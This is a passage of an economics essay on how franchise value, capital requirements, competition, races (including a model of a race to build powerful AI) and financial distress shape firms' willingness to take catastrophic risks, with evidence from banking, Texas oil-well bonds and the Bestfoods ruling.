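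Let mP be the yearly profit of a prudent bank and mG the average yearly profit of a gambling one, counting the possibility that the gamble fails. Let θ be the probability that a gambling bank survives the year. The discount factor δ is what the owners would give today for a dollar next year, so δ = 0.9 means 90 cents. A prudent bank never fails in this model, and its value is

mP + δmP + δ²mP + … = mP/(1 − δ).

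A gambling bank earns next year's profit only if it survives this year, so each later term also carries a factor θ, and the total is mG/(1 − θδ). Prudence is at least as good for the owners when mP/(1 − δ) is no smaller than mG/(1 − θδ). Rearranging gives

mG − mP ≤ (1 − θ)δmP/(1 − δ).

The left side is what the gamble adds to this year's average profit. On the right, δmP/(1 − δ) is the value today of all the prudent bank's profits from next year onwards, and 1 − θ is the probability that the gamble destroys that value. This is the earlier condition, with mG − mP as g, 1 − θ as d and the value of the later profits as F. The owners have not put in any capital yet, so A is zero.

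The decision can be close. In one example, a bank has $200 million of deposits and pays 3 per cent interest on them. Prudent loans return 8 per cent, so it earns $10 million a year. Risky loans return just under 10.4 per cent with a probability of 95 per cent, and otherwise the bank gets back only half of what it lent. Its average profit from gambling is $14 million. With δ = 0.9, the later profits it would earn by staying prudent are worth 0.9 × 10/0.1 = $90 million.

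Gambling earns the owners an extra 14 − 10 = $4 million this year but costs them an average of 0.05 × 90 = $4.5 million in future profits, so they choose prudence. The prudent bank also has the higher full value, at $100 million compared with $96.6 million for the gambling one.

The same condition determines whether it is worthwhile to gamble once and then return to prudence. The owners would again gain 4 and face a 5 per cent chance of losing 90. If one gamble is worthwhile, so is another the following year, and the owners keep gambling until the bank fails.

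Prudence is also better for society here, because the deposit insurer would have to pay $106 million if the gamble failed. Its expected loss is $5.3 million, so society would refuse gains below that amount, while the owners refuse gains below $4.5 million. The two thresholds are fairly close because the value of the bank's future profits is not much smaller than the shortfall in deposits it could leave. For the firm that could do $5 trillion of harm, the owners' threshold was only a fifth of society's. Real bank failures can do far more damage than this example includes. Hellmann and colleagues cite World Bank figures in which banking crises cost governments up to 40 per cent of a year's national output.

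### Impatience and small probabilities

Small changes can reverse the balance of 4 against 4.5. In the following table, one number changes at a time, while average profits stay at 10 and 14.

| Discount factor (δ) | Chance of failure when gambling (1 − θ) | Gain this year ($ million) | Expected loss of future profits ($ million) | Owners choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5% | 4 | 4.5 | Prudence |
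| 0.95 | 5% | 4 | 9.5 | Prudence |
| 0.80 | 5% | 4 | 2.0 | Gamble |
| 0.90 | 4% | 4 | 3.6 | Gamble |
| 0.90 | 1% | 4 | 0.9 | Gamble |

Impatient owners gamble because distant profits are worth little to them. Owners switch from prudence to gambling when their discount factor, δ, falls below about 0.889, which means they discount the future at more than 12.5 per cent a year. Owners who discount it at 11.1 per cent are therefore prudent. Hellmann and colleagues find that as δ approaches 1, future profits become so valuable that no finite one-year gain justifies risking them.

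An owner who plans to sell the shares next year may still care about the bank's later profits, because the buyer will pay for them and the seller loses that price if the bank fails first. But if buyers cannot tell a gambling bank from a prudent one, the seller can collect a year of gambling profits and then sell at the prudent bank's price. The seller still bears the risk that the bank fails before the sale, but not any risk that remains afterward.

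The last two rows of the table matter more for catastrophes. If the gamble becomes less likely to fail and the harm stays the same, society's expected loss and the smallest gain the owners would accept fall in the same proportion. But the gain from cutting a corner does not have to fall with the probability of disaster. At a 1 per cent chance of failure, the owners refuse only gains below $0.9 million, so they would accept the $4 million.

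Suppose that a failure at this lower probability would do five times as much harm, $530 million instead of $106 million. Society's expected loss from gambling would still be $5.3 million, but the owners' expected loss would fall from $4.5 million to $0.9 million because they cannot lose more than the bank. They would accept this gamble even though they would refuse the one that fails more often and does less harm. Franchise value therefore has the same weakness against tail risks as ordinary assets, although at a larger scale.

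Owners who gambled would also usually seem to have been right. A bank whose gamble carried a 1 per cent chance of failure each year would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten years, and would earn on average 40 per cent more than its prudent competitor in each of them. If the chance of failure were 5 per cent a year, the bank's chance of surviving the decade would be only 60 per cent.

### Sudden switches and too much caution

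Owners switch abruptly from prudence to risk-taking when F falls far enough. In the plant example, they run every test while F is above g/d − A = 1/0.02 − 20 = $30 million and skip them all once it falls below that. Suarez finds the same abrupt switch in a model where banks can choose any level of risk up to a limit set by the regulator. Looser regulation, less market power or higher interest rates can each trigger it. He calls this "bang-bang" behaviour and thinks it may explain why solvency problems appeared so suddenly across American banking in the 1980s, when conditions had changed only gradually.

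A regulator could easily misread such an industry, because the owners' good record is weak evidence of how close they are to taking more risk. A firm whose franchise value, F, is just above the threshold for prudence behaves exactly like one with twice as much. The size of F relative to the gains from taking risks would be a better guide, though outsiders can observe neither very precisely.

Marcus's result also means that a valuable charter can make a bank extremely averse to risk. This is good for society only if the risks it avoids would do more harm than good. Suppose the failure of the bank's risky loans would cost the insurer $20 million instead of $106 million, and another bank would then take over its customers. Society's expected loss from the gamble would be 0.05 × 20 = $1 million a year, less than the owners' gain of $4 million. The owners would still refuse, because they would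 lose an average of $4.5 million in future profits and would not count the profits of the bank that replaced theirs. A firm like this may decline to develop a useful drug or make a sound loan to a new business.

The same franchise value F can restrain owners too much when the danger is moderate and far too little when it is enormous, depending mainly on how the harm H compares with what the owners stand to lose.

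### Capital requirements and the cost of safety

If owners take too much risk because they have too little to lose, an obvious remedy is to make them put more of their own money into the firm. Bank regulators do this through capital requirements, which make a bank fund part of its lending with its owners' money instead of deposits. If the loans fail, the owners' money is lost first. Hellmann and colleagues call this the capital-at-risk effect, and most earlier analysis considered only this effect.

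They add a second effect, which works the other way. Capital is expensive, meaning that its owners want a higher return than prudent lending brings. If it were cheap, they say, regulators could demand enough to stop all gambling, and banks would readily agree. A bank that must hold more capital earns less each year, so its franchise value falls and its owners have less reason to protect the bank.

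Suppose the regulator requires the bank in the example to add capital equal to 10 per cent of its deposits, or $20 million. The bank also lends this money at 8 per cent, but investors require a 12 per cent return, so prudent profit after the cost of capital falls from $10 million to $9.2 million. The gain from gambling falls from $4 million to $3.37 million, because a failed gamble would now also cost the owners their $20 million. This capital-at-risk effect makes prudence more attractive by $0.63 million. But the expected loss of future profits also falls, from $4.5 million to 0.45 × $9.2 million = $4.14 million, which offsets $0.36 million of that improvement. The requirement still helps, but by less than half as much as a regulator who ignored the second effect would expect.

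The second effect is larger for more patient owners, because they give more weight to reduced profits in later years. With δ = 0.95, the expected loss of future profits falls by 0.76, from 9.5 to 8.74. This is more than the 0.63, so the capital requirement slightly weakens the owners' incentive to be prudent. In this example, that happens when the discount factor is above about 0.94.

Hellmann and colleagues prove that there is always some such point when capital is costly, and conclude that more capital increases the temptation to gamble for sufficiently far-sighted banks. The practical importance of this result depends on how close the bank is to gambling. The patient bank in the example still prefers prudence by a wide margin after the requirement, at 8.74 against 3.37. The effect would matter more if the bank's profits were already so low that it barely preferred prudence.

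A requirement imposed on all banks at once can also raise the return that investors demand for supplying capital, and Hellmann and colleagues argue that it may lower returns on lending as well. Both effects reduce franchise value. If they are strong enough, no increase in required capital makes banks more prudent. Hellmann and colleagues accept that if the cost of capital and the returns on lending stay fixed, a high enough requirement will always stop the gambling, though at greater expense than necessary.

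Their alternative is to raise F directly by limiting the interest that banks may pay on deposits. If the bank in the example pays 2.5 per cent instead of 3, its prudent profit rises to $11 million and its later profits are worth $99 million. Gambling would now gain the owners $3.95 million this year and lose them an expected $4.95 million of future profits. Prudence is therefore worth $1 million more to them than gambling, compared with $0.5 million more before any regulation and $0.77 million more under the capital requirement. Depositors pay for this improvement by receiving $1 million a year less in interest.

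Hellmann and colleagues show that in their basic model, a regulator who uses only capital requirements can always do better by adding a limit on deposit rates, making someone better off and nobody worse off. They withdraw the claim that nobody loses when the cost of capital and the return on lending can vary, because some borrowers might then be worse off.

The United States limited deposit rates for decades under Regulation Q, with mixed results. Banks could not compete by offering more interest, so they used free toasters, new branches and advertising, which consumed part of the profits that the limit protected. After the 1973 oil shock, the limit was below inflation, so deposits lost real value and depositors had a reason to move their money elsewhere.

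Hellmann and colleagues therefore suggest a looser ceiling on deposit rates, set at a fixed margin above the return on government bonds of similar length. A prudent bank would seldom want to pay that much, but a gambling bank would, because it earns more on each extra deposit and so wants to grow quickly. The ceiling would slow the gambling bank's growth and reduce what it could gain by gambling, while leaving the prudent bank free to set its own rates.

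## When competition, races and financial distress undo that prudence

The bank refused to gamble because gambling would have gained its owners $4 million this year but cost them an average of $4.5 million in future profits. Suppose new competitors halve the yearly profit from prudent lending, mP, from $10 million to $5 million, while the gain from gambling stays at $4 million. The bank's later profits are now worth 0.9 × 5/0.1 = $45 million, and a 5 per cent chance of losing them costs $2.25 million on average. This is less than the $4 million gain, so the owners gamble.

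If profit falls because the bank has to pay its depositors more, the gain from gambling rises slightly, to $4.25 million, because a bank that fails never pays the extra interest. The owners then switch to gambling as soon as prudent profit drops below $9 million. A rise in the deposit rate from 3 to 3.5 per cent is enough to bring them to that point.

### Competing for the means to gamble

At a deposit rate of 3.5 per cent, the owners are indifferent between lending their existing deposits prudently and gambling with them. Hellmann and colleagues show that prudence will not last at that rate, because a gambling bank earns more on extra deposits. Suppose a bank could attract $4.5 million of new deposits by raising its rate by a tenth of a percentage point. It would pay $0.2 million more a year on the $200 million it already holds. A prudent bank would earn about the same amount on the new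 deposits, so it would gain nothing. A gambling bank would earn an average of 6.4 cents on each new dollar instead of 4.4, and would gain about $0.1 million a year. So it raises its rate, takes deposits from its competitors and gambles with all of them. Hellmann and colleagues prove that if competition is strong enough and nobody regulates the banks, the only outcome in which all banks behave alike is one where they all gamble.

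The cost of starting a bank limits this process, because newcomers stop entering once a bank is worth no more than that cost. In the example, a bank is prudent only if it is worth at least $90 million. If starting one costs $95 million, entry stops before banks start gambling. If it costs only $50 million, the government could charge at least $40 million for a licence, a remedy Hellmann and colleagues suggest. They would still want a ceiling on deposit rates, because limiting the number of banks does not stop the existing ones from bidding for each other's deposits.

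Outside banking, competition sometimes makes firms safer. Trout reviews the theory and finds that when accidents hurt customers, safety is part of the product's quality, and firms may compete on it, occasionally to excess. In the simplest models, competition doesn't change how much care firms take to avoid accidents that hurt outsiders. But competition can reduce safety when safety depends on research that a firm must pay for in advance. Suppose a research programme costs $10 million and saves 50 cents of expected liability on every unit sold. One firm selling 30 million units would save $15 million, so it pays for the programme. Five equal firms sharing the same market would save only $3 million each, so none of them pays, although together they would still save $15 million. If the findings leak to competitors, each firm has even less reason to fund the research. There is little evidence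 on whether this happens. Trout cites an early study that found more investment in pollution control in concentrated industries, and later work that contradicts it.

### Racing for a franchise nobody owns yet

The earlier condition for prudence assumes that the owners already have F and could lose it. A firm developing a new technology may instead be racing others to win F, which changes the condition. The derivation below extends the earlier condition to this case and is not a published result.

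Let q be the firm's chance of winning the franchise if it is prudent, and let e be the amount by which taking the risk raises that chance. Assume that a prudent firm has no accidents, that an accident takes everything from the owners, and that a firm which loses the race keeps its assets. Prudence is then worth A + qF. Taking the risk is worth g + (1 − d)(A + (q + e)F). Owners prefer prudence when

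g + eF < d(A + (q + e)F).

For an established firm, with q = 1 and e = 0, this is the old condition, g < d(A + F). In a race, however, F appears on both sides. Each extra dollar of franchise value adds e to the temptation and d(q + e) to the expected loss. A larger F therefore favours prudence only if

e < d(q + e).

This requirement is hard to meet. Suppose the shortcut adds two percentage points of accident risk. If the firm has a 50 per cent chance of winning, a bigger prize makes it more careful only if the shortcut improves that chance by less than about one percentage point. If it has a 5 per cent chance, the limit is about a tenth of a percentage point. Shortcuts that save a useful amount of time will usually improve the chance by more than that.

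Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which has $100 billion of assets and could do $5 trillion of harm, still has to win its $900 billion franchise. A shortcut would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, worth $9 billion, and bring no other gain. The table gives the largest added probability of catastrophe that the owners would accept in return.

| Chance of winning if prudent | Added risk accepted if F = $900 billion | Added risk accepted if F = $1,800 billion |
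|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98% | 1.04% |
| 50% | 1.61% | 1.77% |
| 5% | 5.84% | 8.65% |

The firm with an even chance would impose an average loss of about $80 billion on outsiders to gain $9 billion, and it would take much of that gain from its rivals. Doubling the prize makes every firm in the table less careful.

Laggards accept more risk because they have less to lose. If a firm takes the shortcut, an accident costs it an average of $154 billion in the last row of the table, compared with $919 billion in the first. These figures rest on the assumption that the shortcut helps every firm equally, but a firm that is hopelessly behind may gain nothing from it. The shortcut is probably most tempting to a firm that is behind but close enough to catch up.

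### A model of the race itself

The derivation takes the rivals' behaviour as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which every team responds to the others. The model also fits any other technology where arriving first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while one with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium,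 in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the cut also adds ε of disaster risk to the one in n races the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(n × enmity), and teams choose that level, up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

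The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following probabilities of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams cut safety more, which agrees with the derivation above. When every team knows every capability, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, which is just low enough to make overtaking unattractive. The leader is therefore less careful when the second team is close behind. In their model of technology races between states, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager likewise find that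 information about rivals can help if they turn out to be far apart and hurt if they turn out to be close together.

Enmity can arise for purely commercial reasons, without any hatred of rivals. Owners who win the race have A + F, owners who lose it have A, and owners whose firm causes a disaster have nothing. On a scale from 0 (disaster) to 1 (winning), losing is worth A/(A + F), so enmity is F/(A + F). For the firm with $100 billion of assets and a $900 billion prize, that is 0.9, and doubling the prize raises it to about 0.95. The match is imperfect, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a disaster is equally bad for all the teams, whichever of them causes it. But a firm with few assets and a large potential prize still comes close to their worst case.

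The best reply is that skill may matter far more than shortcuts. If μ is 4 instead of 1, the probability of disaster for two teams with full enmity falls to zero when nobody knows any capability, 8 per cent when each team knows its own, and 23 per cent when everyone knows everything. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody has measured μ for a real technology, but they show why it would be useful to know how much time a firm saves by being careless. Customers may also prefer the safer product, which is most plausible when they notice the faults. A shortcut then lowers the chance of winning, and e is negative.

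### Firms that are running out of money

A firm can also fail because it earns too little, even without an accident, and spending on safety makes this more likely. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modeled this in their 2017 paper, *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress*. As Trout describes the model, the owners' wish to keep the firm alive can increase or reduce care, depending on whether accidents or poor profits are the greater threat.

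Financial distress can lead the owners of the plant to skip its $1 million safety tests. The tests lower the chance of an explosion by two percentage points, and the owners have $80 million to lose, so the tests are worth about $1.6 million to them and a healthy firm runs them. If the firm is so short of cash that paying for the tests raises the chance of bankruptcy by one point, the tests reduce the overall chance of failure by only one point. That is worth about $0.8 million, less than the tests cost, so the owners skip them. With a larger F, they would run the tests again. But if paying for the tests raised the chance of bankruptcy by three points, the tests would make failure more likely overall, and a larger F would only strengthen the owners' reason to skip them.

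A firm can also take too much care. Suppose the explosion would do $50 million of harm instead of $100 million, and the firm, with $20 million of assets, could not borrow enough to pay. A rich firm would pay the $50 million and stay in business, so it would spend up to $1 million to cut the risk of an explosion by two percentage points. The owners of the poorer firm would lose all $80 million, so they would spend up to $1.6 million. Evans and Gilpatric find that care can exceed the level a fully solvent firm would choose when liability is the main threat. When low profits are the main threat, care falls below even what the ordinary judgment-proof model predicts. Excess care is unlikely for catastrophes, because the harm is larger than everything the owners could lose.

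Their model suits pollution better than product launches. It assumes that profits cluster around one likely value, whereas a firm betting on a new product may either succeed or fail. When profits cluster around two values, care can rise and fall as the firm gets richer. Trout nonetheless thinks the distinction matters for AI start-ups, many of which probably fear falling behind competitors more than a rare liability.

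Distressed polluters behave much as the model predicts. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) followed roughly 350 American firms that went bankrupt and held permits to release pollutants into public waterways. As bankruptcy approached, they exceeded their permitted limits 50 per cent more often. After they filed, the rate returned to what it had been well before bankruptcy, which permanently careless management would not explain. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) finds that firms have more spills when cash flow is low in the same year or was low earlier, but that low future cash flow is not associated with more spills. Spills also rose after outside events cut firms' resources and fell after outside events increased them. Both studies concern fairly ordinary pollution, so they are better evidence about neglected maintenance than about how firms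 treat a remote chance of catastrophe.

### Gambling for resurrection

Lack of cash is one explanation for such behaviour. Another is that owners who have almost nothing left may want more risk. Suppose a firm owes $100 million and has only $90 million. If it closes today, the lenders get $90 million and the owners get nothing. The owners find a bet that leaves the firm with $150 million one time in ten and $70 million otherwise. The bet lowers the firm's value by $12 million on average, but the owners gain an average of $5 million because they keep $50 million if it succeeds. The lenders lose an average of $17 million.

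Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Hellmann and colleagues cite studies by Edward Kane and by Rebel Cole and co-authors that document it among banks. In the race condition, an insolvent firm has A = 0 and q = 0, since it has no future unless it takes the risk. Prudence would then require g + eF to be less than deF, which is impossible if d is below 1. Owners of an insolvent firm gamble to regain the same prospect of a valuable future that restrains owners of healthy firms.

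Prompt closure prevents this, and Hellmann and colleagues assume it in their model. Real regulators are slower, and most dangerous industries have no regulator that can close a firm because its finances are weak. Distress can also reduce the danger by forcing a firm to shrink. Preliminary work by Bellon and Boualam (2024), *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, finds that oil and gas firms pollute more intensively as their finances worsen, which fits the risk-taking account. But a firm that sells wells or stops drilling pollutes less in total, even if it runs the remaining wells badly.

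### Borrowing against a valuable business

Natalya Martynova, Lev Ratnovski and Razvan Vlahu offer a different challenge to the idea that valuable firms are prudent. They wanted to explain why profitable banks bought untested financial instruments before the 2008 crisis, even though their franchise value should have made them cautious. They argue that a profitable core business lets a bank borrow more, and so make larger risky investments outside that business.

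An example with invented figures shows how this can outweigh caution. Suppose a side bet earns the owners an average of 1 per cent of the amount staked and raises the chance that the whole bank fails by one percentage point. Suppose also that lenders will finance side bets of up to twice the value of the core business after subtracting $30 million for existing commitments.

| Value of core business ($ million) | Largest side bet ($ million) | Average gain ($ million) | Expected loss of core business ($ million) | Owners choose |
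|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Prudence |
| 100 | 140 | 1.4 | 1.0 | Side bet |

If the more valuable bank could stake only $40 million, it would refuse the bet, because it would be risking $100 million to gain $0.4 million. Franchise value still discourages a bet of any given size, but it also lets owners make a larger one.

The argument holds only if lenders will finance the side bets without charging for the risk, as insured depositors might. Some dangers also don't grow with borrowing. For example, skipping one round of tests saves $1 million no matter how much the plant's owners can borrow, though a larger loan might let them build a second plant.

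### Managers, founders and diversified shareholders

Every version of the condition so far assumes that decisions are made by owners who would lose A and F. In a large company, managers usually decide, and part of their pay may be share options. Suppose the shares are worth $100 and a manager holds options to buy at $100. A risky project would leave the shares worth either $130 or $60, with equal probability. Shareholders would lose an average of $5 a share, while the manager would gain an average of $15 on each option.

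Fear for their careers makes managers cautious about ordinary failures, but has little effect on how they treat rare ones. If a disaster would cost a manager $20 million of future earnings, an extra 0.1 per cent chance of one costs her $20,000 on average, which a modest bonus would outweigh. She may also have left the firm before the disaster happens. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who argues that short tenures and quarterly earnings reports make it hard to hold managers accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

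Founders often stay longer and keep most of their wealth in the company, so they have more reason to protect it. Overconfidence is more likely to be their weakness. In the race for the $900 billion franchise, a founder with an even chance of winning should, out of self-interest, refuse a shortcut that adds 2 per cent to the risk of catastrophe. But he accepts it if he believes his team's skill reduces the added risk to 1 per cent. Trout reports research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and that older firms in industries that have already seen a catastrophe manage such risks better.

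Good intentions are not enough to prevent these mistakes when many firms decide separately. Trout applies to AI developers what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. If ten well-meaning firms each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step to be safe, and their errors are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one takes it.

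Diversified shareholders can have more reason for caution than other shareholders, because they also own firms that a catastrophe would harm. Suppose that $2 trillion of the $5 trillion catastrophe would fall on other companies in their portfolios. If they also own the $900 billion franchise, a shortcut that adds 0.1 percentage points of risk costs them about $3 billion on average, compared with about $1 billion if they owned only the franchise. In a race, they may own the rivals too, and then they gain nothing when one of their companies takes the prize from another. But owning the rivals can also make them indifferent to which company survives. If a rival they own would take over the customers after an accident, they would not lose F at all.

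Shareholders with small stakes also have little reason to investigate a company's safety. An investor with 0.1 per cent of the shares who spends $1 million on a safety study bears the whole cost but receives only a thousandth of any increase in the company's value. If a founder holds most of the votes, the investor could not change a decision even if she knew about it. The value of her portfolio also excludes the deaths and ruined homes of people who own no listed shares.

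## What banks, oil producers and polluters have done

If owners respond to what they stand to lose, their behaviour should change when a new law, a court ruling or a new competitor changes that amount. Economists have looked for such changes in oilfields, factories, banks and airlines. The better studies use an event that changed what owners stood to lose at some firms but not at others. Comparing rich firms with poor ones is not enough, because bad management can make a firm both poor and careless.

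### Texas requires oil producers to post bonds

The operator of an exhausted oil well should plug it so that oil, gas and brine don't leak into groundwater. An operator that runs out of money may leave the well unplugged, and the state may eventually have to plug this "orphan well". In 2001 Texas passed a law to stop small producers escaping these costs. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), producers had to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers based the price on a firm's ability to pay and its safety record. The cover could be a surety bond, in which a third party promises to pay if the operator does not.

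Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the bond requirement by comparing firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not need one yet, in the same month. This comparison was possible because the requirement took effect for each firm when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them.

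Many small producers left the industry. The table shows the share of producers that left each year, from estimates in Boomhower's online appendix. Years run from March to February, so 2002 is the year the requirement took effect.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
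| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

These were very small businesses. A fifth of Texas producers had revenues below about $27,000 a year, while the largest fifth had more than about $1 million. Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the overall exit rate by roughly five to seven percentage points in 2002. Exit rates were low in 2003, which suggests that some of the firms that left would have done so soon anyway.

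The smallest 80 per cent of firms also cut their output by about 5 per cent when they became subject to the requirement. Licence renewals in the three years before and the three years after had no measurable effect on output. In 2002 the smallest 60 per cent of producers transferred 15.6 per cent of their leases (the tracts on which they operated wells) to other firms, compared with 9.0 per cent in a normal year. Most of the production that small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records, but some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower thinks some of the production that stopped may have cost society more than it was worth, which would make it an example of the excessive activity that limited liability encourages.

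Firms leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about three a month afterwards. The number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65 per cent across all firms and by 76 per cent among the smallest 80 per cent. Violations of the state's water-protection rules fell by 25 per cent overall. The American Economic Association notes that this drop came from small drillers, that large ones showed no meaningful change, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the market. The improvement therefore came partly from firms taking more care and partly from careless firms leaving. Neighbours benefit equally from both, but only the first is evidence that owners chose to take more care.

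The evidence on blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, is more striking but less secure. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69 per cent in Texas after the law passed. Boomhower estimated a fall of 51 per cent when he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, but the data are consistent with anything from about 5 to 97 per cent. Half of the blowout records lack the permit number that would identify the operator, so he could not check whether the improvement came from the small firms that the law affected most. He looked for other explanations and found that the other Texas rule changes of 2001 and 2002 were mainly procedural.

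In Texas, the state's claim for environmental costs is paid before those of secured lenders, unlike in the bankruptcy cases described earlier, where lenders with collateral collect before accident victims. A Texas producer therefore cannot shield its equipment from the clean-up bill by borrowing against it. A similar bond requirement might have different effects where producers can do this.

The harm from each well was also modest compared with industrial disasters. Boomhower roughly estimates that an orphan well does $120,000 of damage, nearly all of it through the risk to groundwater. That is more than four years' revenue for any producer in the smallest fifth, which makes such a firm judgment-proof against even one bad well. But an insurer can easily cover that amount.

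### Handing the hazard to a poorer firm

Texas required small producers to show that someone could pay what they might owe. Earlier changes in American liability law increased what firms might owe without requiring this, and small firms seem to have responded in the opposite way. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied dangers that take years to appear, such as exposure to a substance that causes disease decades later. A large manufacturer may still have the money to pay when the claims arrive, so it has a reason to contract the dangerous part of the work out to a small firm.

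In a later chapter on the same subject, Ringleb and Wiggins link the liability changes of the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They conclude that such divestiture may be a significant problem. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that liability alone favours thinly capitalised firms. Tougher liability drew small firms into dangerous work, but in Texas a requirement to prove that they could pay drove them out, which suggests that the effect of liability on an industry depends on whether firms must have the money to cover it.

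Firms enter an industry for many reasons, which weakens this evidence. New federal agencies for workplace safety and the environment also began work in the early 1970s, and small employers may have found it easier to avoid inspection. A count of new corporations does not show whether larger firms created them, or moved hazards into them, to escape liability.

Later research by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked American oil and gas wells as firms sold them to one another. Wells that earned little were especially likely to be sold, and to go to firms with lower revenues. The transferred wells produced similar amounts in later years and were less likely to be plugged, so the environmental risk remained, even if firms sold the wells because small specialists could run them more cheaply. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil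 and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging at $20,000 to $180,000 per well, so a firm can save a lot by selling a well to a buyer that will never pay it. The main doubt is whether the wells that firms sold were already harder to plug, or had more years of production left, than those they kept.

The bond requirement did not end the problem in Texas either. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy there in one year of the pandemic, leaving many abandoned wells. The required bond depends on how many wells a company has, and a bond set too low covers only part of the cleanup cost. A fall in oil prices hurts many producers at once, so their bonds come due together.

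### Parent companies after the Bestfoods ruling

The plant owners in the earlier example reduced their exposure to liability by moving the plant into a subsidiary. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made that protection more reliable, and its ruling provides the most direct test of how parent companies respond to such protection.

The case concerned the Superfund law of 1980, which makes the owner or operator of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) puts the average cost of a clean-up at $43 million, and the bill can bankrupt the company responsible. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In seven of the eleven regional circuits, a parent could be liable as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some circuits, merely had the power to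 control it. The other four made the parent pay only if it had abused the corporate form, which is the usual test for piercing the corporate veil.

In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. After the ruling, a parent owed the clean-up costs only if a court pierced the corporate veil or the parent had itself operated the polluting facility. Choosing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget did not count as operating the facility. The ruling gave parents new protection in seven circuits and changed little in the other four.

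Akey and Appel tracked toxic releases from 1994 to 2003 at plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants in the two groups of circuits, accounting for changes that affected all of a parent's plants or all users of a particular chemical. They focused on ground pollution, including landfills and leaks, because Superfund clean-ups target it. In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution at plants whose parents had gained protection rose by about 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. The rise was about 17 per cent among subsidiaries of listed companies.

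Several checks support the view that the ruling caused the increase. Plants without a parent company showed no change, although they were in the same regions and faced the same local economy. Air and water pollution, which Superfund clean-ups rarely covered, did not change measurably. The two groups of plants had also followed similar trends before the ruling. The increase happened even though regulators still inspected working sites and controlled their waste disposal under a separate federal law.

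Output and employment stayed about the same, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution. Instead, plants made fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. These changes fell by 15 to 17 per cent in Akey and Appel's main estimates, and by up to 35 per cent in others. Better record-keeping and maintenance schedules did not become less common. The plants resemble the firm in the earlier table of care levels that keeps the cheap precautions and drops the expensive ones.

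The response came mainly from financially weak companies. Subsidiaries that paid their suppliers late polluted more after the ruling, while those with better payment records did not. A solvent subsidiary pays for its own clean-up, so its parent gains nothing from the new protection. The increase was about three times as large where the parent was close to financial distress. It was also concentrated in firms whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, as the value of share options does. Akey and Appel warn against reading too much into these subgroup results, because the plants they compare within each group also differ in other ways.

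Investors may have noticed the benefit. Over the week or two around the oral arguments, shares in the most affected parent companies gained roughly 0.8 to 1.5 per cent more than shares in others, after adjusting for general market movements. There was no similar gain when the Court announced its decision, which investors may have expected by then. The subsidiaries became less creditworthy, with the share that had a high-risk credit score rising by about a percentage point from an average of 4.3 per cent.

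The size of the rise in pollution is less certain than its direction. About 85 per cent of the observations record no ground pollution, and Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. On that scale, a plant that goes from zero to 100 pounds counts for about as much as one that goes from 1,000 to 100,000. The average therefore mixes plants that started to pollute with plants that polluted more, and can't be converted into a total weight of extra waste. Adding 1,000 pounds instead of one made no material difference to the result, which is somewhat reassuring. The ruling also divided the country into only eleven circuits, so the data contain fewer independent comparisons than plants. The result held when they left out each circuit in turn.

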